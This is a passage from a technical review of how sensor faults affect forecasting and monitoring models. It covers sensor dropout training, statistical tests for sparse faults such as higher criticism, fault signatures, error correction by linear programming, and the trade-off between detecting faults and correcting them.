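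A channel-dependent model could use neighbouring sensors to make up for the bad readings. *Towards Robust Real-World Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a trade-off in which channel-independent models lose the relationships between sensors, while channel-dependent models use them but overlook missing data.

The most harmful fault for PatchTST on Traffic was a gap in the data from all sensors. Such a gap leaves no healthy sensors to protect or borrow information from, so neither type of model can avoid the loss by treating sensors differently. The same fault was the worst for every other model except Chronos-2, which did worst with stuck sensors.

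PatchTST may degrade more than most models because it rescales each sensor's recent history by its mean and standard deviation. Frozen readings change both, which alters every value the model receives from that sensor and the level of its forecast. Adding a similar rescaling step to four other models reduced their clean error on Traffic by 0.063 on average, but increased their degradation by 0.267 and their fault-time error by 0.071. Channel independence does not explain PatchTST's greater degradation, since DLinear in its standard form also forecasts each sensor separately and has the lowest degradation on Traffic.

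A separate test on the transformer data suggests how much a fault matters when it affects the sensor being forecast. Windmann and colleagues gave the models data from seven sensors but had them predict only the oil temperature over the next 96 hours. PatchTST's degradation was 1.76 under the worst fault, a weakened signal. The benchmark's rules apply this fault to the oil temperature sensor in about 29% of cases. If PatchTST uses only that sensor's history, as its standard version does, the fault has no effect in the other 71%, so its error in the affected cases must average more than three and a half times the clean error.

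Degradation for the other trained models ranged from 1.40 to 1.82, so keeping the sensors separate gave PatchTST no clear advantage. For a six-hour forecast, PatchTST's degradation rose to 6.22, although its error during the fault fell from 0.195 to 0.112. The ratio was large because the short forecast was very accurate without faults.

Two versions of the same architecture can respond very differently to a sparse fault. On the air quality data, PatchTST's degradation was 1.38 and 1.35 in two training runs but 3.46 in a third, although clean error was almost the same in all three. The worst fault in the third run was a spike, which changes a single reading in each affected sensor's history. Windmann and colleagues then compared 14 versions with similar validation error. The four that combined a larger embedding with a high learning rate had an average degradation of 2.39, compared with 1.33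 for the other ten.

### Training with sensors switched off

Training on faulty data can reduce the harm without changing how a model connects its sensors. Windmann and colleagues trained models on faults related but not identical to the benchmark's. This reduced PatchTST's degradation on Traffic by 0.09 to 0.24 in three runs. The average reduction across five architectures was 0.01 to 0.04.

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested a simpler method called sensor dropout. For each training example, it sets each sensor's signal to zero with 20% probability, but always keeps at least one sensor. The task was to detect whether a short eight-channel recording contained an event. The recordings came from Japanese seismometers, an optical fibre in a Utah borehole and vibration sensors on industrial machinery.

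Kurosawa trained three simple models this way, along with CEPHALON, a larger model with eight parallel branches and three output units. The table gives the chance that a model scores a random recording with an event higher than a random one without an event. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | All channels working | 4 of 8 lost | 7 of 8 lost | Heavy noise (−2.5 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.572 |
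| Temporal convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.532 |
| Small transformer | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.805 |
| CEPHALON | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.939 |

The convolutional networks lost little accuracy when half their channels failed, but noise lowered their accuracy almost to chance. The transformer lost more accuracy than they did when channels failed and less under noise. The noise had about 1.8 times the power of the signal and affected all eight channels, so learning to rely on intact channels offers no obvious protection against it, much as neighbouring sensors cannot help during a gap that affects all of them.

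Only CEPHALON was also trained without sensor dropout. With four channels lost, training with dropout raised its score from 0.741 to 0.982. The simple models probably benefited from dropout as well, but the size of their benefit is unknown because no versions were trained without it.

Dropout also raised CEPHALON's score under even heavier noise, from 0.603 to 0.899 at −5 dB. Kurosawa concludes that training is the main cause of CEPHALON's tolerance to noise. However, the two convolutional networks had the same training and scored only 0.512 and 0.502 at that level, so the architecture must matter too. CEPHALON still scored 0.853 with only one branch and one output unit active, so the parallel branches are not the main reason.

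The lost channels in these tests contained only zeros, as they had during training. A stuck sensor's reading or a default value looks much more like real data, so these results do not show that sensor dropout protects against either.

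## When dense mixing hides a fault from a detector

An operator needs a fault detector to find silent faults, such as a stuck sensor. Altinses and Schwung recommend local layers for detecting them because dense layers dilute faults. But reversible mixing destroys no information, so it hides a fault only from detectors unsuited to the form the fault takes after mixing.

### One fault among 1,024 readings

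Suppose 1,024 sensor readings are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one sensor starts to read 6 too high. A simple detector raises an alarm if any reading's absolute value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of about 4.1, the alarm goes off 5% of the time when all the sensors are healthy and 98% of the time when the fault is present.

Suppose a layer now multiplies the readings by an orthogonal matrix whose weights are all 1/32 or −1/32. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the vector of readings without changing its length. The noise in the outputs is still independent with a standard deviation of 1, but the fault now shifts every output by 6/32, or about 0.19. The same detector raises an alarm only 7% of the time, hardly more often than with no fault.

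A third layer mixes the readings only within blocks of 8, with weights of 1/√8 or −1/√8. The fault shifts each of the eight outputs in one block by 2.1 and does not affect the other 127 blocks. Few of these outputs exceed 4.1, but the fault is clear from the sum of their squares, which averages 44 in the faulty block and 8 in a healthy one. A threshold of about 28.5 on this sum keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the blocks at 5%.

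The table shows how often three tests raise an alarm when the fault is present, in percent. Each test has a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Test | No mixing | Mixing in blocks of 8 | Full mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single value | 98 | 23 | 7 |
| Largest sum of squares in a block of 8 | 91 | 91 | 7 |
| Sum of squares over all 1,024 values | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Orthogonal mixing doesn't change a sum of squares, so the last row is the same in every column. That sum is a poor test for the fault because the fault adds only 36 to it, less than its normal standard deviation of about 45.

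A detector that first reverses the mixing recovers the original readings and the 98% alarm rate. If the designer doesn't know the matrix and every direction of shift is equally likely, the best test is the total sum of squares. The fault would then have to be about 13 instead of 6 for the same alarm rate. This gap grows with the number of readings. Among a million readings, a fault of about 7 is enough if the detector can reverse the mixing, compared with about 70 if it can't.

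A persistent fault is easier to detect because successive sets of outputs can be averaged. If the noise is independent from one moment to the next, averaging five sets raises the alarm rate of the test on the total sum of squares from 20% to about 98%. After full mixing, the test on the largest value would need about 50 sets to reach that rate.

### When a fault affects some features but not all

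Statisticians have studied how the best test depends on the number of shifted values. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, consider n independent readings, of which a fraction n^(−β) shift upwards by √(2r ln n). A larger β means fewer shifted readings, and a larger r means a bigger shift. For β between ½ and 1, detection becomes possible when r exceeds the following boundary:

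- β − ½, if β is at most ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is above ¾

Above the boundary, the error rates of the best test go to zero as n grows. Below it, every test fails.

The test on the largest value reaches this boundary only when β is at least ¾, so it suits very sparse faults. Donoho and Jin also analyse Fisher's method, which adds up evidence from all the readings. It fails throughout this range of β for shifts up to √(2 ln n), because the few shifted readings change the total by less than its random variation.

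A single fault among 1,024 readings corresponds to β = 1, just outside the range of the theory. As β approaches 1, the boundary approaches r = 1, which here is a shift of about 3.7. An unmixed fault of 6 exceeds that shift, so the theory is consistent with the example, where a test on the largest value suits such a fault.

Partial mixing can spread a fault over so many features that the largest value doesn't stand out, but too few to change the total much. Donoho and Jin's test for such cases, higher criticism, develops an idea from the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist is proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism counts the readings beyond a cut-off, measures how many standard deviations that count is above the number expected by chance,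 and takes the largest excess over many cut-offs.

Donoho and Jin simulated a million readings, 1,000 of them shifted by 2.04. Above a cut-off of 2.04, chance alone gives about 20,900 readings and the shift adds 480, an excess of 3.3 standard deviations. Above 4.07, chance gives about 23 and the shift adds 21, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. The most informative cut-off is twice the size of the shift. Few readings of either kind exceed it, but shifted readings make up a much larger share of those that do. The total sum of squares rises by 2.9 standard deviations, and a test on the largest reading with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the shift only about 43% of the time.

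A designer can use higher criticism without knowing β or r, which would help when a network layer spreads faults by an unknown amount. But the theory describes very large samples. In one of Donoho and Jin's calculations, 100,000 of ten billion readings shift by 1.5. Even at the best cut-off, the expected excess is 2.29 standard deviations, below the approximate alarm threshold of 2.50.

The theory also covers sums of squares within groups, as in the blocks of 8. For any fixed group size, the detection boundary is the same as for single readings. The loss from mixing within small blocks therefore vanishes as the number of readings grows. In the example with 1,024 readings, this loss is the drop from 98% to 91%.

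Network features need not follow a normal distribution. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes later work on signals that change the spread of a reading as well as its average. It also describes tests for use when the noise distribution is symmetric but otherwise unknown.

### Using correlations between features

Features are usually correlated to some extent. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise*, prove that such correlations make sparse signals easier to detect if the test uses them. In the extreme case, the noise is identical in every reading and the detector can subtract it. Standard higher criticism gains nothing from correlations because its score doesn't depend on the order of the readings.

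Hall and Jin's method first multiplies the readings by a matrix that makes the noise independent. This mixes neighbouring readings and spreads each signal over several of them. In their example, where each of 100 readings has a correlation of 0.4 with its immediate neighbours, a signal of size 1 becomes a run of values of about 1.12, −0.56, 0.28 and so on.

The second step gathers each run back into one value, using the known pattern as weights. This gives a signal of about 1.29 against noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is stronger than the signal at the start. Hall and Jin gather the signal this way because higher criticism responds more to the strength of signals than to their number.

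The same reasoning applies to a fault that a convolution has spread over a few neighbouring outputs. If the detector knows the pattern and the noise is independent, the fault is about as detectable as a single shift equal to the Euclidean length of the pattern. For example, shifts of 3, 4.2 and 3 in three neighbouring outputs are as detectable as one shift of about 6.

A detector that uses correlations has to estimate them from fault-free data. Hall and Jin calculate that for very sparse signals, the record of past noise should be somewhat longer than the set of readings being tested. They recommend gathering over short runs, because wide runs make the noise in the gathered values more correlated.

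### Known mixing gives each sensor a signature

If a layer has weight matrix W, a fault of size d in input i changes the outputs by d times column i of W. Engineers call this column the fault signature of sensor i. To test for a fault in that sensor, a detector multiplies each output by the matching entry in the column and sums the results. In the example with full mixing, the 1,024 small shifts combine into a score of 6, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The columns are at right angles to one another, so the fault doesn't affect the scores of the other sensors. The detector can therefore find the fault and identify the sensor as easily as before mixing.

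Isolation becomes harder when two signatures point in similar directions. Suppose one of two sensors has a fault of size 6, their signatures both have length 1, and the detector chooses the sensor with the higher score. If the signatures are at right angles, the detector almost always chooses correctly. It is right 94% of the time at an angle of 30 degrees and only 70% at 10 degrees, even though the fault is equally easy to detect in each case.

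In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching*, Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues (2026) call a fault detectable if it makes the system behave differently enough from normal, and call two faults identifiable if the system's behaviour differs enough between them. They compare behaviour over a whole period because two faults can look alike at one moment and diverge later.

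*A Robust Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis scheme based on Recursive Dempster-Shafer Combination Rule* (Cartocci, Napolitano and colleagues, 2022) uses signatures to identify faulty sensors in data from six flights of a light aircraft, a Tecnam P92. A linear model predicts each of eight sensor readings, such as airspeed and roll angle, from the other seven and four further signals. The difference between a reading and its prediction is the residual. A fault in one sensor moves the list of eight residuals along that sensor's signature, so the system looks for the signature closest in angle to the residuals. This works for any fault that is large compared with the model's normal errors. Cartocci and colleagues also chose the model's weights to put the signatures at right angles to each other while keeping the residuals small in normal flight.

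Their system detects whether there is a fault using a different quantity, a weighted sum of all 12 signals that stays close to zero in normal flight. It can miss faults in a sensor whose weight in this sum is near zero, even if that sensor's signature is distinctive. The linear model is also less accurate during manoeuvres, so the system relies less on new evidence when the pilot or autopilot moves the controls a lot.

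A network with ReLUs doesn't have one fixed signature for each input, because the set of active units changes with the data. For a small fault, a detector can use the derivatives of the features at the current input as the signature. A large fault can switch units on or off, changing the direction in which the features move.

### Correcting errors with a dense matrix

Some methods of error correction rely on dense mixing. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao (2004) consider a sender who encodes a list f of n numbers as a longer list Af of m numbers. The receiver knows the matrix A, which is dense. A few of the m numbers arrive with errors of any size, so the receiver gets y = Af + e, where most entries of e are zero.

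The receiver first multiplies y by a matrix F chosen so that FA = 0. This removes the message and leaves Fe, which depends only on the errors. Many lists of errors could produce the same Fe. The receiver chooses the one with the smallest l1 norm, which can be found efficiently by linear programming. Subtracting these errors from y gives Af, from which the receiver can calculate f.

The simplest case is a single number sent three times. Suppose the sender transmits 5, 5, 5 and the receiver gets 5, 5, 40. The differences between neighbouring entries, 0 and −35, are Fe in this example. The errors (0, 0, 35) would produce these differences, but so would (−35, −35, 0), which corresponds to a message of 40. The first list has an l1 norm of 35 and the second 70, so the receiver chooses the first and recovers the 5. In this case the method is equivalent to taking the median.

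Dense mixing helps here because changing any part of the message changes many of the transmitted numbers, so a few errors can't make one message look like another. If some part of the message affected only one transmitted number, an error in that number would be indistinguishable from a change to that part of the message.

The decoder also mixes the errors densely. When A is random, F is dense too, so a single error usually changes every entry of Fe. Candes and Tao prove that decoding succeeds if every small group of F's columns is close enough to orthogonal. For random matrices with m = 2n, their proof guarantees exact recovery only when fewer than about 0.023% of the entries are wrong. In their experiments, recovery worked with up to about 17% of the entries wrong when m = 2n, and up to about 34% when m = 4n.

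Real measurements also contain small errors everywhere, such as rounding errors. Candès and Randall (2006), in *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, show that related methods can handle these small errors and the large ones at once. The recovered message is nearly as accurate as if the large errors had never occurred.

This approach can work for sensors if their readings depend on a smaller number of underlying quantities through a known linear rule. The 1,024 independent readings have no such redundancy. A detector can find the shifted reading by comparing each reading with the normal range, but it can't calculate the correct value from the other sensors.

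### When information is really lost

A network can lose information about a fault when it averages, compresses or clips its features, or adds noise to them. For example, taking the mean of the 1,024 readings is equivalent to keeping one output of the full mixing and discarding the other 1,023.

If a network keeps 512 of the fully mixed outputs, the score for the faulty sensor's signature falls from 6 to 4.2 standard deviations and exceeds the threshold of 4.1 in 57% of cases. With 256 outputs, the score averages 3 and exceeds the threshold in 15% of cases. Mixing before compression spreads the loss evenly over all the sensors. If the network discards half of the original readings without mixing them, it loses some faults completely and leaves others as visible as before.

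Without noise, a sparse fault can remain detectable after compression. In Candes and Tao's method, the matrix F reduces m numbers to m − n, and the receiver can still recover the errors exactly if there are few enough of them.

Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every output reduces the score to 4.2 standard deviations, the same as discarding half of the outputs. Hall and Jin prove that extra noise never makes it easier to distinguish readings with a signal from readings without one.

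When a ReLU clips the readings, dense mixing beforehand can make a fault easier to detect. Suppose the faulty sensor reads 6 too low. If the ReLU acts directly on each reading, the faulty one almost always becomes 0, but so do about half of the healthy ones, so the fault is invisible. If full mixing comes first, about half of the outputs stay positive and keep their small shifts. The zeros also carry some information, because the fault makes them slightly more likely in some outputs and less likely in others. A detector that uses the signature can then detect the fault about as well as it could detect one of size 5.4 without the ReLU.

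### Smearing in sensor monitoring

Many monitoring systems predict each sensor's reading from the others and flag the sensor with the largest residual as faulty. A faulty reading can distort the residuals of healthy sensors because it is an input to their predictions.

For example, suppose sensors A and C normally show the same value and sensor B shows four times that value. A model predicts A as C, B as 2A + 2C, and C as B/4. If A reads 1 too high, the residuals for A, B and C are 1, −2 and 0. B has the largest residual in magnitude, even though it is healthy. The full pattern still identifies A, because a fault of 1 in B would give residuals of 0, 1 and −0.25, and a fault of 1 in C would give −1, −2 and 1.

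In *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems*, Cao, Niazi and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with a neural observer, which estimates a system's hidden state from sensor readings and uses the estimate to predict those readings. They simulated ten interacting oscillators, with sensors on five of them. A fully connected network calculated the state estimate, so an error in one sensor could produce a large residual (the difference between the actual and predicted readings) for another. Large residuals therefore showed that a sensor was faulty but did not reliably show which one.

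Their solution uses how fast each residual changes. When a sensor's reading jumps, its own residual jumps immediately. The observer's internal state can change only gradually, so the error takes a little time to reach the predictions for other sensors. Until then the fault is still local, and a spike in the residual's rate of change identifies the faulty sensor.

This worked when one sensor failed completely and when two sensors suddenly shifted at different times. It also worked, with a short delay, when random noise or an oscillation grew gradually. But when one sensor drifted smoothly, the system detected the fault and couldn't identify the sensor. The observer followed the false readings, and no residual changed fast enough to produce a spike. Cao and colleagues set the spike threshold using simulations without faults or noise. Measurement noise also makes residuals change quickly, so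 noisier sensors would probably need a higher threshold, which would make slow faults even harder to locate.

Another approach is to discourage the prediction model from combining sensors. In *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs*, Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues (2019) used a recurrent network to predict eight sensors at a petrochemical plant from their past readings. To make what they called a disentangled network, they added a training penalty that grows with the covariances between the network's predictions. In one example, the ordinary network identified the wrong sensor as faulty unless the faulty one was off by at least 15% of its average value. With the penalty, this threshold fell to about 5%. With a penalty aimed at that one sensor, the network identified it correctly at every offset shown, but they warn that this can make faults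 in other sensors harder to identify.

They then added offsets of 5% to 30% to one randomly chosen sensor in each of 100 trials. The disentangled network identified the faulty sensor in 83% of trials, which they describe as significantly better than without the penalty. One of the eight sensors varied in such a complex way that offsets in this range were undetectable. If faults in that sensor always count as failures, the highest expected accuracy is 87.5%, and the network reached about 95% of that.

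With two or three faulty sensors, checking every possible combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Haldimann and colleagues instead start with the sensor that has the largest residual, estimate its offset, subtract it from the readings and rerun the predictions. If the residuals shrink, they keep the sensor on the list of faulty ones and move on to the next candidate. Correcting a faulty reading also removes its effect on the other predictions, so this procedure partly reverses the smearing. The predicted and true sets of faulty sensors overlapped by 83.3% on average, measured as the number of sensors in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

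They also tried choosing the candidates by minimising an l1 norm, as Candes and Tao do, but this reduced the overlap to 80.3% or less. This version treats the predictions as fixed when it estimates the offsets, so it doesn't use the way a fault spreads into other predictions, which Candes and Tao's decoder gets from the matrix F.

The penalty made detection worse. Readings from sensors on related parts of a plant are normally correlated, so accurate predictions of them should be too. By discouraging this correlation, the penalty makes the predictions less accurate and the residuals noisier, which hides small faults. Haldimann and colleagues therefore use an ordinary network to detect a fault and then a disentangled one to identify the faulty sensor. This detected smaller offsets than using the disentangled network for both tasks.

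They also compared the ordinary recurrent network with a fully connected network of similar capacity, using the same rule to detect faults from the residuals. The two performed about equally well on average, although the recurrent network was more sensitive to faults in some sensors. Both networks could combine all eight sensors, so this comparison doesn't show whether a more local network would have detected the faults better.

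## Detecting a fault and correcting it call for opposite treatment

A fault detector needs features that change when an input is faulty, while a corrector needs features that stay the same. Altinses and Schwung give the two jobs to different parts of one system. A local encoder preserves the traces of a fault for a detector, and a dense block removes them before reconstruction. On three robotics datasets, the system restored corrupted data more accurately overall than six other methods. But the researchers did not test whether a dense encoder would have made detection worse, and their results suggest that the two jobs still interfere with each other.

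### Why one feature cannot do both jobs

A detector's features should respond to faults but not to normal changes, and a corrector's output should do the reverse. Suppose two thermometers in the same tank normally agree, and one starts to read 4 degrees too high. The difference between the readings jumps from 0 to 4, which makes it a good feature for a detector. The average moves by only 2, so it estimates the temperature better than the faulty reading does. If both thermometers are working and the water warms by 10 degrees, the difference stays at 0 and the average rises by 10.

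A system can compute both the difference and the average from the same readings. The conflict arises only when one set of features has to serve both detection and correction, for example when a detector reads the features of a network trained only to give correct answers. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier with two inputs that both normally vary with a standard deviation of 1. The correct label depends only on the sign of the first input, apart from a little noise, so the classifier can ignore the second. If it does, and the second input jumps to 1,000, the answer stays correct but the features show no trace of the fault. The researchers call it feature collapse when a network gives abnormal inputs the same features as normal ones.

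### How sensitive the encoder must be

Altinses and Schwung express the conflict through a network's Lipschitz constant L, the greatest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. Let E(x) be the encoder's output, or code, for an input x. Suppose the detector needs clean and faulty codes to be at least m apart, and a fault n changes the input by a Euclidean length of |n|. Then

m ≤ |E(x + n) − E(x)| ≤ L|n|,

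so L must be at least m/|n|. With m = 0.5, the margin used in the paper, a fault of length 2 requires an L of at least 0.25, and a fault of length 0.1 requires at least 5. A corrector needs a small L instead, because a fault can then change its output by at most L|n|.

L describes only the direction in which the network is most sensitive, so a large L does not guarantee detection. A network that multiplies one sensor's reading by 100 and another's by 0 has an L of 100 but cannot reveal a fault in the second sensor. Detection needs a lower limit on sensitivity in every direction a fault might take. In a two-dimensional test, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that a training penalty against high sensitivity alone was not enough to identify unfamiliar inputs. A penalty against both high and low sensitivity worked much better, although they caution that it does not ensure sensitivity in every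 direction.

Multiplying every code by 10 makes L, normal variation, and the distance between clean and faulty codes all ten times as large, so faults are no easier to detect.

### The detect-and-correct system

Altinses and Schwung build their system in four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on clean pairs of camera images and motion readings. Its decoders reconstruct the data from the encoders' codes. The encoders use convolutions to keep the effects of a fault local.
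2. Freeze the encoders and decoders.
3. Add faults to the inputs and train a detector to distinguish clean data, sensor faults and camera faults.
4. Train a corrector with four fully connected layers to turn the codes of faulty inputs into those of the clean originals.

In the proposed industrial version, only codes that the detector flags as faulty pass through the corrector. The rest go straight to later processing. This saves time and avoids altering good data, but any fault the detector misses goes uncorrected.

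A common alternative is a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct clean data from corrupted inputs. Altinses and Schwung reject it because this training rewards the encoder for giving clean and faulty inputs the same code, so the detector has little to distinguish them by. The objection applies to a detector that receives only the codes. If the detector could also compare the input with the reconstruction, good denoising would help it. For example, if a freeway sensor is stuck at 2% and the reconstruction gives 15%, the 13-point gap reveals the fault.

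The corrector needs dense layers mainly because information about a corrupted input's correct value has to come from other inputs. If something blocks the camera's view of a robot arm, the motion readings may still show where the arm is. Altinses and Schwung also argue that spreading an error makes it easier to average out. But spreading alone does not shrink an error, since an orthogonal matrix can spread it without changing its Euclidean length. The corrector still has to learn which patterns come from faults and remove them.

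### How well it worked

The table shows detection results in percent. Recall is the share of cases in a category that the detector identified, and precision is the share of its verdicts for that category that were right.

| True state | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.9 | 92.9 |
| Sensor fault | 83.9 | 99.7 |
| Camera fault | 86.0 | 99.6 |

The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.933 over the three categories. The detector classified 15.9% of sensor faults and 13.9% of camera faults as clean, but it rarely confused the two types of fault. Altinses and Schwung suggest that the missed faults were too small to stand out from normal variation.

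The precision is high partly because faults were common in the test. The figures imply that about a third of the samples were faulty. If only one sample in 1,000 were faulty, the same detector would still raise an alarm on about 0.1% of clean samples, and roughly half of its alarms would be false.

For correction, the researchers measured the error of the reconstructed camera and sensor data. On the first dataset, the combined test error was 0.523 (in hundredths), compared with 0.835 for the best of the six other methods. The error rose to 0.645 without the regulariser, a set of measures meant to control the network's sensitivity. However, the researchers removed several measures at once, including gradient clipping, which directly limits the size of training updates, not the network's sensitivity to its input. They also reported no detection scores for this comparison, so it does not show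 that the regulariser eased the conflict between detection and correction.

The researchers also estimated a Lipschitz constant above 2 for the detector and about 0.01 for the corrector. The corrector's estimate may describe only its response to faults. It cannot hold for all changes to the input, because the frozen decoders need different codes for different clean images. A good corrector must therefore leave clean codes almost unchanged, which requires a constant of about 1 or more.

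### Signs that the two jobs still interfere

The corrector's training combines two opposing losses. Let D be the distance between the block's outputs for the clean and faulty versions of an input. The contrastive loss, max(0, m − D), pushes the outputs apart until D reaches the margin m, while the similarity loss, D², pulls them together. With weight a on the contrastive loss and b on the similarity loss, the total for one pair is smallest at D = a/(2b), or at D = m if m is smaller. With the stated settings of a = 0.1, b = 1 and m = 0.5, the minimum is at D = 0.05, a tenth of the margin.

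Elsewhere in the paper, Altinses and Schwung apply the contrastive loss to the encoder's codes instead. That would avoid the contradiction, but the encoder is frozen by then, so the loss could not change its codes.

In the paper's own test, shifting the weights from separation towards similarity improved correction but lowered detection accuracy from 98% to 84.5%. If the detector relied only on the frozen codes, training the corrector differently should not affect it. The drop therefore suggests that the detector depends on features that the corrector's training changes, and that the system does not fully separate detection from correction.

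The detection scores are also hard to reconcile. The stated settings give similarity ten times the weight of separation. The F1 score in the main results is 0.933, but in the test of different weights it was below 0.80 at that ratio. It was about 0.88 with equal weights and came close to 0.95 only when separation had 100 times the weight of similarity.

The most important missing comparison is the same system with a dense encoder. Detection might not get worse, because a trained detector could learn how the encoder mixes its inputs and use that to find faults that have spread. A second useful comparison would be a corrector with local layers, which would test whether correction needs dense mixing.

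### Evidence that spreading protects the output

Independent studies give some support to the idea that spreading information helps keep a network's output correct. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, trained image classifiers to have more or less class selectivity. They define a unit's selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average response to the class that activates it most and b is its average response to the other classes, so a unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Low selectivity means information about each class is spread over many units.

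Reducing selectivity in a ResNet18 raised its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet images with natural corruptions by as much as 4%. The improvement remained for 12 of 15 types of corruption after adjusting for differences in clean accuracy. The researchers conclude that spreading the information dilutes the changes that corruption causes.

However, the same networks became more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, because small changes to the input had a larger effect on the output. When selectivity was low, both natural corruption and attacks also changed the features along more independent directions, so a wider spread accompanied better results under corruption but worse results under attack. The experiment is indirect evidence about how dense layers handle a few bad inputs, because most of the corruptions alter the whole image and the experiment changed what the units learned while leaving their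 connections the same.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) imitated hardware errors in three language models by flipping single bits in the weights or internal features. In the last transformer block, the most resilient part was a layer that widens the features, from 3,072 to 16,384 values in one model. Faults in the layer that narrows them again lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three models.

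Huang and colleagues conclude that widening spreads an error over more values and averages it out, while narrowing concentrates it. But they simulate computation errors by changing a value after a layer has produced it, so the widening layer cannot have spread a fault in its own output. The narrowing layer that follows mixes that fault into all of its outputs. A fault in the narrowing layer's own output does not go through this mixing. The result may therefore show that a dense layer after the fault helps, whether that layer widens or narrows.

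The size of the error also matters. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit number can turn 0.01 into about 655. In one model, such flips reduced accuracy on the same questions to 62.8%, while flips of any other bit left it above 80%. Mixing, like a plain average, offers little protection against a large enough error.

Liu and Chen (2026) test this more directly in *Rotated Robustness*. They traced severe failures in a small language model to faulty weights that multiplied one unusually large feature. It reached about 6, while most others stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same weight error did roughly 30 times as much damage there. Their defence multiplies the features X by an orthogonal matrix Q and the weights W by its transpose. The output stays the same, apart from rounding, because (XQ)(QᵀW) = XW. If Q spreads the large feature evenly over many positions, no single weight has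 such a large effect.

Liu and Chen tested this on the language model Qwen2.5-7B by flipping about 0.03% of its weight bits at random. The original model failed badly in 3.4% of 1,000 trials, and the rotated one never did. The defence also helped against an attacker who chose which bits to flip. Across eight models, the attacker needed only 2 to 18 flips to make the originals fail, while six of the rotated models withstood 100.

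In this case, spreading the healthy signal protects the output, much as dense mixing protects a message in Candes and Tao's error correction. But the faults are in the weights. The equation (XQ)(QᵀW) = XW holds for any X, so if a sensor reading is wrong, the rotated layer gives the same wrong output as the original. Huang and colleagues also injected faults inside the network, so neither study shows that dense layers correct faulty inputs.

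### Other ways to divide the work

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found a similar conflict in image classifiers that have to flag images of unknown classes. Many methods train the classifier to be uncertain about such images, but the uncertainty can carry over to slightly noisy images of known classes and reduce accuracy by about 15%. The researchers separated the uncertainty used for detection from the uncertainty in the classification, and report the best detection results without the loss of accuracy under noise. They tested unknown classes and noise across whole images, so their results support separating detection from classification but do not favour a particular type of layer.

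*Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) describes a bank of recurrent networks, each designed to respond to faults in one sensor and ignore faults in the others, so the network that responds identifies the faulty sensor. The method worked in simulations of a vehicle's rolling motion.

A detector can also make correction much easier by turning a wrong value into a missing one. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested models that estimate a quantity such as tyre temperature from other sensors, using nine datasets and ten types of fault, with one faulty sensor at a time. The table compares versions of one transformer. Errors are relative to the original model's error on clean data, calculated from the published averages. Degradation is each version's error under faults divided by its own error on clean data.

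| Version | Clean error | Degradation | Error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.716 | 1.72 |
| Encoder trained to reconstruct faulty sensors | 1.20 | 1.272 | 1.53 |
| Trained with sensors switched off at random | 1.27 | 1.482 | 1.88 |
| The same, with a perfect detector | 1.27 | 1.034 | 1.31 |

The encoder trained to reconstruct faulty sensors reduced the average error under faults but raised the error on clean data, from about 6.9 to 15.5 beats per minute on heart rate data. Switching sensors off during training did not help on its own, because the increase in clean error outweighed the reduction in degradation under faults. This training worked well only when a detector identified the faulty sensor and the system replaced its readings with their average from the training data, which the model had been trained to handle.

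Brandt and colleagues assumed a detector that never makes mistakes. If it missed 15% of faults, about the rate in Altinses and Schwung's system, and the missed faults were as harmful as average, degradation would rise from 1.034 to about 1.10. Most of the benefit would remain, and degradation would rise less if the detector missed mainly small faults.
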